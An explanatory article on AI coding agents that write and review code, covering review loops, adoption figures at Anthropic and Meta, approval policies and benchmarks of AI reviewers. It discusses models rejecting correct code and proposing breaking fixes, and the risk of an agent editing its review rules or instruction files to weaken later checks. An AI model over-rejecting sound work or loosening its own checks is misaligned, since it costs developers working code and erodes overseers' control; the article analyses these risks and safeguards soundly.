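# AI coding systems that review their own output and rewrite their own instructions: what automated review can and cannot guarantee

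## Code review, coding agents and the loops around them

In code review, someone other than the author inspects a change to a program, usually before the change goes into use. Until recently, people both wrote and reviewed the code. Language models now do much of both, and some systems also let a model edit the instructions that the writing and reviewing models follow.

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in repeated steps to finish a software task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. The software around the model, called the harness, provides its tools, context and rules and controls when it runs. The agent or person that produces a change is the writer, and the one that inspects it is the reviewer. The same model can fill both roles with different prompts.

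### From request to release

Suppose an online shop has a function that charges a customer's card. The function sends a request to a payment provider and, if no reply comes within ten seconds, sends it again. Retrying is usually right, but sometimes the provider received the first request and took the money, and only the reply was lost. The customer then pays twice. The usual fix is an idempotency key, a unique label sent with the request so that the provider can recognise a repeat and ignore it.

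A developer passes the complaint to a coding agent. The agent finds the function, adds a key on a branch (a separate copy of the code) and opens a pull request, or PR. A PR is a proposed change that others can check before anyone merges it into the main version. *About pull requests*, from the code-hosting company GitHub, describes this as turning changes "into a conversation", with comments tied to particular lines and a lasting record of what changed and why.

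The new PR sets off automatic checks. Under continuous integration (CI), developers frequently add code to a shared repository, and a server builds the program and runs its tests each time. Errors surface early, and GitHub's *Continuous integration* adds that developers have less code to search for the cause. A test runs a piece of the program and compares the result with an answer that somebody supplied. Engineers use the word "oracle" for whatever decides whether a program's behaviour is right, such as a test, an older system, a specification or a person. If none of the shop's tests imitates a lost reply, CI will pass both the faulty function and the repaired one.

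GitHub's *Pull requests* lists what a reviewer can use: the description and discussion, the history of the branch, the results of the checks, any automated findings, and the diff, a line-by-line comparison of old code and new. A finding is one problem that a reviewer reports. A miss is a real fault that the reviewer does not report, and a false alarm is a reported fault that is not real.

Many teams block the merge until at least one collaborator has approved the change and every required check has passed, as Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* explains. Then someone merges the PR and the shop releases the new version. If double charges continue, or something else stops working, the team can revert the merged change, which restores the old code but does not refund customers who were charged twice.

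### The two jobs of review

Code review began as a way to find faults. In 1976 Michael Fagan described formal code inspections at IBM, with separate stages for planning, preparation, inspection and rework. These inspections could take up to three percent of a project's total effort, according to *The End of Code Review* (2026). Lighter reviews, done in a software tool without meetings, later replaced them.

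These lighter reviews found fewer defects than their users expected. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, studied Microsoft teams in 2012. Of the 873 programmers and testers who answered their survey, 44% named finding defects as their first reason for reviewing. But when the researchers sorted 570 review comments, only 78 (14%) concerned defects. Of those, 65 dealt with logical slips such as a wrong condition, and five concerned security. Suggestions for tidier or more readable code made up 29% of the comments. Bacchelli and Bird favour the explanation that finding a defect takes a deeper understanding of the change than any other part of review, and that reviewers often lack it. Reviewers who already knew the files gave more detailed comments and found subtler problems.

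The other purpose of code review is to spread understanding of the code. After a review, at least two people know how the shop handles a lost reply, so one can fix that code if the other leaves. Sixteen of the 17 people the researchers interviewed gave this kind of learning as a reason to review.

A model can review code without anyone learning from the review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company, in which each question went to only part of the group. 62% agreed that review now feels less like mentoring, and 19% disagreed. Respondents split 43% to 38% on whether review had become less valuable for keeping up an understanding of the codebase, a difference too small to settle the question. More worryingly, 49% said they now more often meet developers who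 cannot explain or justify their own change, while 26% said less often. These are impressions from one company, and about nine in ten of the people invited did not answer.

*The End of Code Review* argues that coding agents replace human inspection, and it cites the Microsoft study on how rarely human reviewers find defects. This is a fair objection to relying on human review to catch defects, but it leaves open who will understand payment code, for example, once no person has read it.

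### Three loops

Much of the discussion of these systems uses the one word "loop" for processes that change different things and stop for different reasons.

The inner loop runs inside every coding agent. The model calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next step. To fix the payment bug, the agent writes a test in which the provider takes the money but its reply is lost. The first run produces two charges. The agent adds the key, reruns the test and gets one charge, then reports that it has finished. A time limit or a stated goal can end this loop, but often only the model's own final answer does.

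In a review loop, a reviewer reports findings, a writer changes the code in response, and the two steps repeat. Here the reviewer notices that the key exists only in the server's memory. If the server restarts between the two attempts, the function makes a fresh key and the provider charges again. The writer responds by computing the key from the customer's number and the amount, so that a restart produces the same key. This resolves the finding, but a customer who deliberately buys the same voucher twice now pays only once, because the second purchase looks like a repeat. A revision like this, which makes something that worked fail, is a breakage. An order number would make a better key, but the next round may or may not catch the problem. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) draws the same distinction in general terms, noting that a useful comment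 can still lead to an incomplete repair and that a later change can reverse a good one.

Such a loop can fit in a single shell script. In *Replacing prompts with loops*, the programmer Zarar (2026) published one that repairs flaky tests, which can fail and then pass on a second run. The script runs all the tests and, when some fail, sends Claude a summary of the failures. Claude edits the code. Codex then receives only the resulting patch and must reply in a fixed format, either "ok" or a list of findings, for at most five rounds. The script stops after three clean runs in a row or twenty runs in total, and opens one PR if any code has changed. Zarar used the script for all the counting and stopping, and the models for diagnosis and judgement. In one case Codex pointed out that a repaired test might never fail, because the surrounding code suppressed the errors the test would raise.

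The instruction loop changes text that agents read. An instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or REVIEW.md, holds rules and project knowledge that an agent reads at the start of its work. An instruction revision is a change that a model proposes to an agent's prompt, instruction file or stored memory. Prompt optimisers, which try many wordings and keep the one that scores best, are also part of this loop. After the payment fix, a model might read the discussion and propose adding "Always derive the idempotency key from the order number" to AGENTS.md.

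That advice is good for the shop's vouchers, but it causes a bug for a subscription, where one order leads to a charge every month, because February's payment would look like a repeat of January's. The difficulty is with the acceptance gate, the test or decision that determines whether a change to code or instructions is kept. The gate can run the lost-reply test on the payment function, but checking the new sentence would require predicting its effect on code that nobody has written yet.

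### From Self-Refine to loop engineering

Two papers of March 2023 stated the basic ideas. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had one model write a draft, criticise it and revise it, with no further training and no outside help. Each new version depends on everything before it:

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}}, x, y_0, f_0, \ldots, y_t, f_t)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $p_{\text{refine}}$ the prompt that asks for a revision, $x$ the task, and $y$ and $f$ the successive drafts and criticisms. The average gain over seven tasks was about 20 percentage points. In a task that asked for faster programs, GPT-4 improved from 27.3% to 36.0%. In mathematics it improved only from 92.9% to 93.1%, because the models could not detect their own mistakes. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the mathematical answers was that everything looked good. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers,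 the gain rose above five points.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a memory. After a failed attempt, the model writes itself a short lesson, and the harness includes that lesson in the next attempt at the same task. Instruction revision grew out of this method, although an instruction file is kept after the task ends and a Reflexion lesson was not. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the method solved 91%, against 80% for GPT-4 alone. On 50 hard problems in the language Rust, the plain model solved 60%, and the full method, in which the model also wrote and ran its own tests, solved 68%. With the lessons but without the tests, the score fell to 52%, because the agent could not tell when its code was already right and went on to damage it. Models have improved enormously since, so these percentages are out of date, but it is still disputed whether such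 methods depend on some outside sign of error.

Developers meanwhile began to put whole agents inside loops. In July 2025 Geoffrey Huntley published the "Ralph Wiggum" technique, a one-line script that repeatedly restarts an agent with the same prompt and an empty context, while its progress is saved in files. By May 2026 several products had built-in commands for recurring or goal-driven runs. In an interview published on 2 June, Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, said "I don't prompt Claude anymore" and described his job as writing loops. Software Mansion's *Designing Loops* reports that he placed this after two earlier stages, writing code directly and steering several agent sessions by hand. On 7 June Peter Steinberger, who wrote the agent program OpenClaw, told his followers that they should be "designing loops that prompt your agents". His post had more than eight million views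 by mid-July. Osmani (2026) named the practice the same day in *Loop Engineering*, but called himself sceptical and warned about the cost of running models this way.

Loop engineering goes beyond review to include any system that starts agents on a schedule or after an event, checks their results and starts them again. Critics called it "a renamed cron job", after the Unix tool that runs programs on a timer. In *Loop Engineering*, Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues (2026) examined practitioners' writings and found no systematic evidence for the claimed benefits. They also searched 36,487 open-source repositories and confirmed autonomous loops in 217, or 0.59%. Automated review was the main use among the loops they found. In 180 of the 217 repositories, events in the repository triggered the agent, mostly to review a pull request. The search could not detect loops that run on a developer's own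 machine, so the true number is higher.

The programmer Armin Ronacher wrote in *The Coming Loop* (2026) that models tend to meet a local failure with a local defence, adding a fallback where a better design would make the bad state impossible. In a loop, every round adds another small defence, until the program looks sturdier but nobody can follow it. He had little success with loops on code he cared about, but found that they worked "astonishingly well" for translating a program into another language, performance experiments and security scanning, where the output is either a mechanical translation or something nobody needs to keep.

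Ronacher thinks the signal that keeps a loop running need not be objective and can be another model's opinion. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, ranks a model's opinion well below a deterministic check such as a passing test, and warns against treating one as the other. These positions are compatible, because a rough opinion can be good enough to decide whether to try again and still be poor grounds for trusting the resulting code.

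### Three strengths of guarantee

People who say that a system "catches" bugs or "ensures" quality may mean any of three things, each of which would need very different evidence.

A proof about code covers every input, including sequences of events too numerous to test. For the payment function, it would establish that the provider takes the money for one purchase at most once, whatever the order of timeouts, lost replies and restarts. But it covers only the property that someone wrote down, and only under its assumptions. A function that never charges anyone also satisfies "at most once". And if the proof assumes that the provider keeps its keys, but the provider deletes them after a day, the proof doesn't cover a retry on the second day.

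Testers measure a reviewer's error rates by giving it changes with known faults and counting the misses, then giving it sound changes and counting the false alarms. These rates may differ on other cases. *Reflexion* reports how often a program was wrong although it had passed the tests that the model wrote for itself. The figure was 1.4% on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, although GPT-4 alone solved the two sets about equally well. On MBPP, the whole method did slightly worse than GPT-4 alone. Two reviewers that each miss a tenth of the faults will together miss a hundredth only if their misses are independent. If their errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to err on the same cases, the second reviewer adds less than its accuracy suggests.

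A record of few failures so far is the weakest of the three. At a conference in June 2026, Cherny said that Anthropic has several Claude agents review its code together and that "we catch pretty much every bug" (Fortune, *I haven't written a line of code in 8 months*, 2026). That may well be true, but the share of bugs caught depends on how many were missed, and a missed bug is counted only when somebody notices it.

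Even after $n$ independent and similar cases without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the usual 95% confidence. If the shop's function has handled 300 lost replies without a double charge, it could still be charging twice in one case out of a hundred. Zarar's script stops after three clean runs, but a flaky test that fails one time in ten will pass three runs in a row 73% of the time. It would take 29 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%.

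## How much code review AI does, and how the process runs

Published figures on AI and code measure at least four different things: how much code AI writes, how many changes AI reviews, how many changes only AI reviews, and how many changes teams merge without a person's approval. A company can be close to 100% on the first two and at zero on the others. At the software vendor Cortex, a bot reviews every pull request first and can request changes, but a human always signs off, according to Cortex's *A practical guide to risk-based code review*.

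### What the figures count

Anthropic has published several figures for how much of its code Claude writes, each with a different scope. According to a June 2026 report, Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In October, *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) gave a figure of about 90% for Claude Code's own code only, but O'Reilly, the technical publisher, has applied that figure to all of Anthropic's code.

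A lower figure from July counts only the PRs that came through one tool. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu said that Claude Tag, an agent that staff call on in the workplace chat program Slack, merges 65% of the product engineering team's PRs. She said the figure was for that team only, not all of Anthropic. Engineers presumably made many of the other PRs with Claude Code. Fung (2026), who directs engineering for Claude Code, wrote in June in *Running an AI-native engineering org* that she didn't think she had seen a commit made without Claude's help in four months.

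Wang reports that Anthropic's monorepo, a single repository that holds many projects, went from about 2,500 changes landing per day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, roughly a twelvefold rise. The Claude Code team, whose review process Wang explains, has its own repository, where merged PRs "more than doubled" between June and September, so the twelvefold rise doesn't describe that team. A count of changes also goes up when agents split the same work into smaller pieces.

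Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that each developer's monthly number of changes rose 51% in a year, and they attribute more than 80% of that increase to AI agents. That 80% is a share of the growth, but it can easily be mistaken for a share of all code. For every 100 changes a year ago there are now 151, and agents account for at least 41 of the extra 51. That makes 27% of the new total, plus whatever agents were already contributing. Over the same year, the average change roughly doubled in length, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

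Anthropic had the same problem with reviewers' time. When it launched Code Review, its product for reviewing PRs, in March 2026, it wrote that code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and that many PRs got "skims rather than deep reads". By then it was running Code Review on nearly every PR at the company. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 16% of PRs received substantive review comments before the new system and 54% did with it. The post doesn't define "substantive". More comments could mean more bugs found, more false alarms or both, so the rise measures the amount of reviewing but not its accuracy. Code Review reported findings on 84% of PRs with more than 1,000 changed lines, at an average of 7.5 findings, but on 31% of those with fewer than 50.

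In the March announcement, approving a PR was "still a human call". By July this was no longer true of all of Claude Code. Wu told Willison that a code owner, the person responsible for a particular area, still reviews every change to the core of the product by hand, while Claude alone reviews many changes to the "outer layers". People reviewed everything at first. Over more than six months, the team ended human review of particular files once it judged that Code Review was "catching 100% of the issues there".

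The evidence for that judgement is limited. While people still read those files, the team could compare human findings with Claude's, but that comparison leaves out any bug that both missed. Once people stop reading the files, the team can no longer make the comparison.

Wu did not say what share of changes only Claude reviews. Wang's goal is for most PRs in the Claude Code repositories to merge with at most one human in the loop, "who can be the author", and with no increase in reverts or incidents. Because the author counts, a PR can meet this goal with no human reviewer. The team measures progress by the number of human approvals per PR, the number of human comments, and how long each PR waits for a person.

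Meta has published a count of changes that went through with little or no human review. By May 2026, its system RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Calculating what share of Meta's changes this represents would require the total number of changes at the company. The count includes some changes written by people that merge immediately and get a human review afterwards. It also includes changes made by deterministic codemods, programs that make the same mechanical edit in many places. Engineers approve the codemod once, and neither a person nor a model then reads each edit. A change "merged without human approval" may therefore still be read by a person, and may not have been reviewed by AI.

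Other companies have begun to sell or adopt the same arrangement. On 1 September 2026 GitHub began letting its assistant, Copilot, submit approvals that count towards the number a repository requires. The feature is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and a new commit cancels the approval. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) gives no usage figures. One engineering team's post, *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore*, describes a process in which a low-risk PR needs one approving review, which can come from Claude, and a high-risk PR needs one from a person other than the author. The title is an unusually direct claim about the share of PRs merged without human approval, but it is one team's description of itself.

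### From the author's machine to release

The Claude Code team's process combines tests, several AI reviews, a decision about human approval and a gradual release. Suppose the online shop with the double charges used this process for its payment fix.

The first checks happen before there is a PR, so they can't block a merge. Claude gets checks it can run, such as tests, a build, or a comparison of a screenshot with the design, and has to show the output. It also runs a linter, a program that flags suspicious or untidy code. A second agent then reads the diff in a fresh context. In the shop's case, that agent sees the new idempotency key and the code around it, but not the conversation in which the first agent decided that keeping the key in memory was good enough. Claude reviews and fixes most changes at least once before they reach a human, which Wang compares to a spellchecker that runs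 while you write.

Opening the PR starts the required CI, which runs linting, type checks, tests on several platforms, and a build with packaging. Any failure blocks the merge. If the shop has added its lost-reply test, CI rejects a version that charges twice. CI won't catch the server-restart problem, because no test simulates a restart.

In the AI review, which comes next, several agents search the PR and the surrounding code for bugs in parallel. In the version that Anthropic sells, each agent looks for a different class of problem, and Anthropic's documentation lists logic errors, security holes, broken edge cases and subtle regressions. One agent might check what happens to the key when the server restarts. Any problem it finds is only a candidate until other agents, the verifiers, vote on it. The review ranks the candidates that pass by severity and posts them on the PR. On the Claude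 Code team, an open finding blocks the merge.

The search and the vote affect different errors. A bug that no searching agent noticed never comes to a vote, so verifiers can't reduce the misses at that stage. They can reduce false alarms, at the price of sometimes rejecting a real bug. Suppose three verifiers each accept 90% of the real findings and 20% of the false ones, and a majority decides. If they err independently, the vote keeps

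$$3(0.9)^2(0.1) + (0.9)^3 = 97.2\%$$

of the real findings, and only

$$3(0.2)^2(0.8) + (0.2)^3 = 10.4\%$$

of the false ones. These rates are invented. The independence is also doubtful, since every reviewer in the process is Claude, as paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer's blog post, objects. If all three verifiers always agreed, the vote would do no better than one verifier, and the figures would go back to 90% and 20%.

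When the review reports a finding, the writer changes the code and the review runs again. The team began limiting this cycle to three rounds after one pull request went through more than fifty overnight.

A separate security review covers the same PR, and its open findings also block the merge. It might flag that a key built from a customer's number will put that number into the provider's logs. An ordinary bug search could easily miss this because the payment works.

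A classifier then checks the change and determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Changes to some paths (files or folders) always need approval from at least one person. If approval is needed, the PR waits for it. The shop's fix concerns billing, so it would wait.

An approved change enters the merge queue, where the checks run again on the newest version of the main code with the change applied. This catches changes that work separately but fail when combined. For example, while the payment fix was under review, another developer may have renamed the order number that the key now depends on. Both PRs passed their own tests, but the second to enter the queue is tested together with the first, and its tests fail.

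After the merge, the new code usually sits behind a feature flag, a switch that turns it on for chosen users without another release. Anthropic's employees use it first. It then goes to the "latest" release channel and later to the stable channel. The author and the engineer on call watch for problems and can turn off the flag, release a fix or revert a broken build.

Such a release catches only faults that appear while somebody is watching. On a busy site, someone might notice a lost reply within hours. The subscription bug would stay hidden until the second month's payment, and by then the change may have reached every customer. Rollback also works much better for a command-line program, whose users can install the previous version, than for payments that have already gone out. A company that copies the Claude Code process may need to rely more on the checks before the merge.

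### Which changes still need a person

In the Claude Code repositories, the paths that always need a person include billing, the automatic updater and the files that configure CI, according to paddo's summary of the October post. This is probably because billing errors cost customers money, a broken updater could prevent users from receiving the repair, and a change to CI can weaken the checks that every later change has to pass. Thariq Shihipar said in the July interview that a code owner must approve any change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives its model. Fung also wants people involved in security-sensitive code, trust boundaries (the places where a program handles input it should not trust), legal questions and matters of product taste.

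An agent's approval never counts as a person's. Otherwise, one agent could write a change to the billing code, two others could approve it, and the record would show that the two-person requirement had been met. The rule guarantees that a person approved the change, but not that they understood the code. Such understanding may be getting rarer. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights the team's statement that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. That was probably true of many large programs before AI, but the people still in the process now approve code that neither they nor a colleague wrote.

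The process then depends on the classifier that either sends a change to a person or lets it through without human review. Meta's RADAR is one example, and Adams and colleagues describe its rules in detail.

RADAR first checks who or what wrote the change. Much of its input comes from RACER, a Meta tool in which an agent carries out prepared tasks such as removing unused code or repairing broken tests. Each task has a runbook, a fixed prompt with instructions and limits. A runbook's changes can land automatically only if, over the past 60 days, the runbook has caused no production incident, engineers have rarely reverted or rejected its changes, and enough of them have landed to judge its record. Each runbook also has a daily limit, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes. Fixed rules then exclude certain code, including open-source code and code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an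 American law on financial reporting.

Next, a machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident and ranks it against others. A threshold of P20 means only the safest 20% may continue. The ranking reduces risk but is far from a guarantee. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging the riskiest 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then contain the remaining 40%, so an unflagged change would carry about 44% of the average risk (0.4 divided by 0.9), and any further reduction would have to come from the other checks.

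The last of these checks is a language model that reads the code. It sorts each part of the change into categories that Meta considers safe, such as new tests, formatting, added logging or the removal of dead code, or risky, such as a possible logic error or a security hole. To accept the change, the model must place every part in a safe category and report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any risk signal sends the change to a person. An accepted change lands after a delay, during which a human can reject it.

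The safe list includes "defensive programming additions", which are close to the local defences that Ronacher complained about. Any one of them is unlikely to cause an incident, so it is reasonable for a system that judges changes individually to let it through. But the damage Ronacher describes comes from hundreds of them, and a risk score for a single change isn't designed to detect that.

RADAR's thresholds are stricter for people than for trusted automation. By default, a change written by a person must be among the safest 5% to land before human review, and it must pass further tests to skip that review altogether. A change from a runbook with a good record only has to be in the safest half. This makes sense because a runbook does one narrow job thousands of times, so its past changes help predict its next one, whereas an engineer may edit a comment one day and rewrite the login system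 the next.

The amount of human review that remains depends on where a company sets these limits. Meta relaxed one threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, and RADAR's approval rate was 60% afterwards. One of Meta's organisations has loosened the score limit for automated changes so far that it hardly filters them, so the language model's review is now the main check. Each time a company loosens a limit, it can save more of its reviewers' time by accepting somewhat riskier changes, and no technical result determines where it should stop.

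### What customers get

The Code Review product resembles the AI review on the Claude Code team, except that by default it doesn't block merges. It posts its findings as comments and labels each one as important, a nit (a minor point), or a bug that predates the PR. It then reports a "neutral" result to GitHub, which, according to Anthropic's documentation, never blocks a merge through GitHub's own rules, however serious the findings. A customer who wants important findings to block a merge must write a CI step that reads the counts from the review's output.

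A neutral result can mean that Code Review found nothing, that it found a serious bug, or that it crashed or ran out of time. The check's title and details show which of these happened, but GitHub's merge rule treats them all the same. If a company reaches its monthly spending limit, Code Review skips the PR and leaves a comment explaining why. How much protection "we run AI review on every PR" offers therefore depends partly on what happens to a PR whose review failed.

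Cost is one reason for customers not to review every change. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. At that price, reviewing 30,000 changes a day would cost $450,000 to $750,000 daily, although small changes cost less than average. Customers can have a pull request reviewed once when it opens, again after every push, or only when someone requests it. They can now also choose between quick, standard and deep reviews.

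Teams can also use REVIEW.md to set which problems Code Review treats as important, which folders it skips and how much evidence a finding needs. A team might require a test for every new payment path. If it excludes a folder of generated code, the review will also skip any handwritten code later added there. The version of the review that developers run on their own machines reads CLAUDE.md but not REVIEW.md, so the same code can pass locally and be flagged on the PR.

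On 23 November 2026 Anthropic began selling much more of its internal process as Claude Ship, which combines Code Review with two agents in beta (*Introducing Claude Ship*, 2026). PR Steward repairs failed checks, resolves merge conflicts and responds to review comments. After each push, it explains what it changed and how to undo it. It doesn't approve or merge changes, but teams can leave that decision to Claude Approvals, which follows a policy file that the team writes.

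A developer can also start much of this with one command, `/ship`. Osmani (2026) explains in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that the command commits the pending work, opens a PR, runs a review, fixes the findings that it "judges as valid", and then watches the PR for up to seven days. The agent that makes the fixes also decides which findings to fix, so if it wrongly dismisses the one about the server restart, someone else has to notice.

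Each rule in the Claude Approvals policy file covers certain paths and sets how many people must approve a change to them and whether Claude may approve it. A rule can also depend on facts, such as the number of changed lines, or on a model's answer to a question, such as how risky the change is. When several rules apply, the strictest takes precedence. The shop could require two people to approve any change in its payment folder and allow Claude to approve corrections to the help pages.

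Anthropic's feature documentation, *Claude Approvals*, warns of several ways a PR can merge without anyone but its author having looked at it. The author can count toward the required number of people, so the person who requested the change may satisfy a rule that requires one person. If the rule requires no people, a PR written by a bot can merge without anyone having seen it. Where GitHub requires one approval, Claude can provide it. Relying on Claude's approval alone departs from the Claude Code team's rule that an agent never stands in for a person, unless the customer's policy separately requires a human. A rule that lets Claude approve also doesn't start a review, so Claude can approve a change that neither a person nor Code Review has examined. To prevent this, a team using the feature has to make a passed review a condition of Claude's approval.

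Anthropic advises more caution than the product requires. Its training page, *ai in the pr review loop*, tells customers to pair AI review with a GitHub rule that requires a code owner's approval. Anthropic also recommends that most customers start Claude Approvals in observe mode, where it shows what it would have decided without enforcing it. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how Anthropic itself corrected some misleading documentation. A product manager asked Claude Tag whether a fix was under way, and Claude Tag opened a PR. Code Review found no blocking issues, a documentation reviewer signed off, Claude Approvals passed it, and the PR merged that evening. This is close to the best case for such a system, because a wrong sentence in documentation is easy to correct later.

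The review policy also needs protection, because an agent that can edit the rules for who reviews its work, or the instructions the reviewer reads, can weaken the checks on all later changes with an edit that looks harmless. Claude Approvals reads its policy from the default branch, so a PR that loosens the rules still has to pass under the old ones. `/ship` does not commit changes to CLAUDE.md, REVIEW.md or the folders that hold Claude's and GitHub's settings, and leaves those commits to the developer. Meta excludes runbooks with "test" in their names from automatic landing, so that agents don't alter the testing system unsupervised. The team that no longer requires human review on most PRs treats changes to its own risk criteria as high-risk, so a person has to approve them.

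The developer Daine Mawer tried Claude Approvals within days of its launch. In *Claude Approvals*, Mawer (2026) calls the idea sound but criticises the permissive starter policy because customers who use it leave the files that steer agents unguarded. He proposes that classifiers should be able to add reviewers but never remove them. A false alarm would then waste a reviewer's time, and a dangerous change mistaken for a harmless one would still go to the usual reviewers. The Claude Code team and Meta both let a classifier remove the human reviewer to save time. If their classifiers mistake a dangerous change for a harmless one, no person looks at it before the merge, and the AI review has to catch the fault.

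## What one AI review catches, misses and wrongly flags

When no person reads a change before it merges, a lot depends on whether the AI review can tell faulty changes from sound ones. The review acts as a classifier, sorting changes into those it flags and those it lets through. Its miss rate is the share of faulty changes it lets through. Researchers usually report recall instead, the share of faulty changes it flags, so a reviewer with 60% recall has a 40% miss rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes it flags. Precision is the share of flagged changes that are faulty. It depends on the code as well as the reviewer, because when fewer changes are faulty, false alarms make up more of the flags.

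Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team submits 1,000 changes and 50 of them contain a serious fault. Its AI reviewer flags 60% of the faulty changes and 5% of the sound ones. It therefore flags 30 faulty changes and about 48 sound ones (5% of 950), so only 39% of its flags are correct. The other 20 faulty changes are among the 922 or so it didn't flag, which is a fault rate of about 2.2%, compared with 5% before the review.

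In general, if $p$ is the share of changes that are faulty, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}$$

$$\text{fault rate among unflagged changes} = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

The same reviewer gives very different results on code with fewer or more faults:

| Faulty changes per 1,000 | Alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Fault rate among unflagged changes |
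|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56 | 11% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 78 | 39% | 2.2% |
| 200 | 160 | 75% | 9.5% |

If the coding agents improve until only 1% of changes are faulty, about nine in ten alarms will be false, even though the reviewer is as good as before. Developers may then stop reading the alarms. On the worst code, most alarms are correct, but nearly one in ten of the changes that pass is faulty, so high precision doesn't mean the unflagged changes are safe.

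### Rejecting correct code

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) measured how often models reject correct code. The study used short Python problems from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, a set of small algorithms with known bugs. It paired a correct program with a buggy one for each problem, for a total of more than 700 pairs. Five models (GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1) read the written requirement and one program and, without running it, judged whether it met the requirement. The simplest prompt asked only for yes or no. Another also asked for an explanation, and the fullest asked for an explanation and, if the answer was no, a corrected program.

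With the plain prompt, GPT-4o rejected 43 of the 164 correct HumanEval programs and accepted four of the buggy ones. With the fullest prompt, it accepted no buggy programs but rejected 120 correct ones, 77 more than before. All five models rejected more correct programs with the fullest prompt than with the plain one on all three problem sets, by 4 to 52 percentage points. Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects. Mistral's rejection rate for correct HumanEval programs, for example, fell from 35.9% to 31.1%.

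Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons the models gave for 4,190 of these false rejections. In 48%, the model claimed a logic error, often without naming an input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, it held the program to an unstated requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Jin and Chen suspect that asking a model for a fix biases it towards finding something to fix.

These models are now old, and the answer key had errors. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment in November with six newer models, mostly the cheaper versions in their families, such as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Farrag found that the MBPP tests in the original materials defined their checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed. Many of the supposedly correct programs were wrong. Even after a first audit against stronger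 tests, 79 of them failed on valid inputs.

Many of the newer models' apparent false alarms were correct rejections of faulty reference programs. With the original scoring, these models rejected 14.9% of the programs labelled correct under the plain prompt and 20.3% under the fullest prompt, compared with averages of 41.9% and 60.7% for the older models. After the first audit, and with Java programs added, the newer models' rates were 10.6% and 16.0%. They fell to 3.7% and 5.9% after Farrag corrected the remaining labels. These final rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for faults mainly in programs that a model had rejected.

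Overcorrection therefore does occur, but much less than it first appeared to, and it seems to shrink further in stronger models. On the labels from the first audit, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6% of correct programs under the fullest prompt, and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8%. But when most code is correct, even a low false-alarm rate can make a large share of rejections wrong. Farrag calculates that if 10 of every 100 submitted programs were buggy, about 35% of the rejections under the fullest prompt would be of correct code, even at the corrected rates. With 30 buggy programs per 100, the share would be 12%.

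The longer prompt does have a benefit. When the models rightly rejected a buggy program, their proposed fix passed the tests 93% of the time. When they rejected a program that had passed the first audit, 17.5% of the fixes failed the tests or didn't run. Among programs still considered correct after the final check, the share was 29%. A false alarm wastes some time when a person reads the review, but an agent that automatically applies every proposed fix can break working code.

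### What counts as a catch

The newer models missed only about 1% of the buggy programs in Farrag's experiment. Those programs were a few lines long and came with a written statement of what they should do. Real pull requests are much harder to review. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of five models on 150 samples, reports results as F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only when precision and recall are both high. F1 was 0.847 on synthetic samples and 0.066 on real pull requests.

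To count misses on real pull requests, researchers need a rule for deciding whether a reviewer's comment identifies the known fault. Much of the difference between published scores comes from researchers using different rules.

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) introduces c-CRAB, a benchmark of 234 tests based on human reviewers' comments on 184 pull requests. One reviewer had pointed out that a function in a chat-bot library would crash on the malformed input `[1]`, so the test supplies that input and requires the function to return "false". An AI reviewer comments on the original pull request, and a separate coding agent, which can't see the test, revises the code based on those comments. If the revised code passes the test, the AI reviewer is credited with catching the problem. Claude Code scored 32.1%, Devin 24.8%, PR-Agent 23.1% and Codex 20.1%.

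c-CRAB's strict scoring rule lowers these scores. In one PR, a human reviewer objected to a field's 200-character limit and wanted a type without one. Claude Code noticed the limit but suggested raising it to 400 or documenting it, which counted as a miss. That test is one of 192, out of 234, that inspect the text of the code. The other 42 run the code, and on those, three of the four tools scored 38.1%. The human comments score 100%, but only because Zhang and colleagues discarded every comment that didn't lead their coding agent to a passing revision. Two of the researchers read 92 of the tools' comments and judged 84% useful. The tools often raised valid points that the human reviewers had not.

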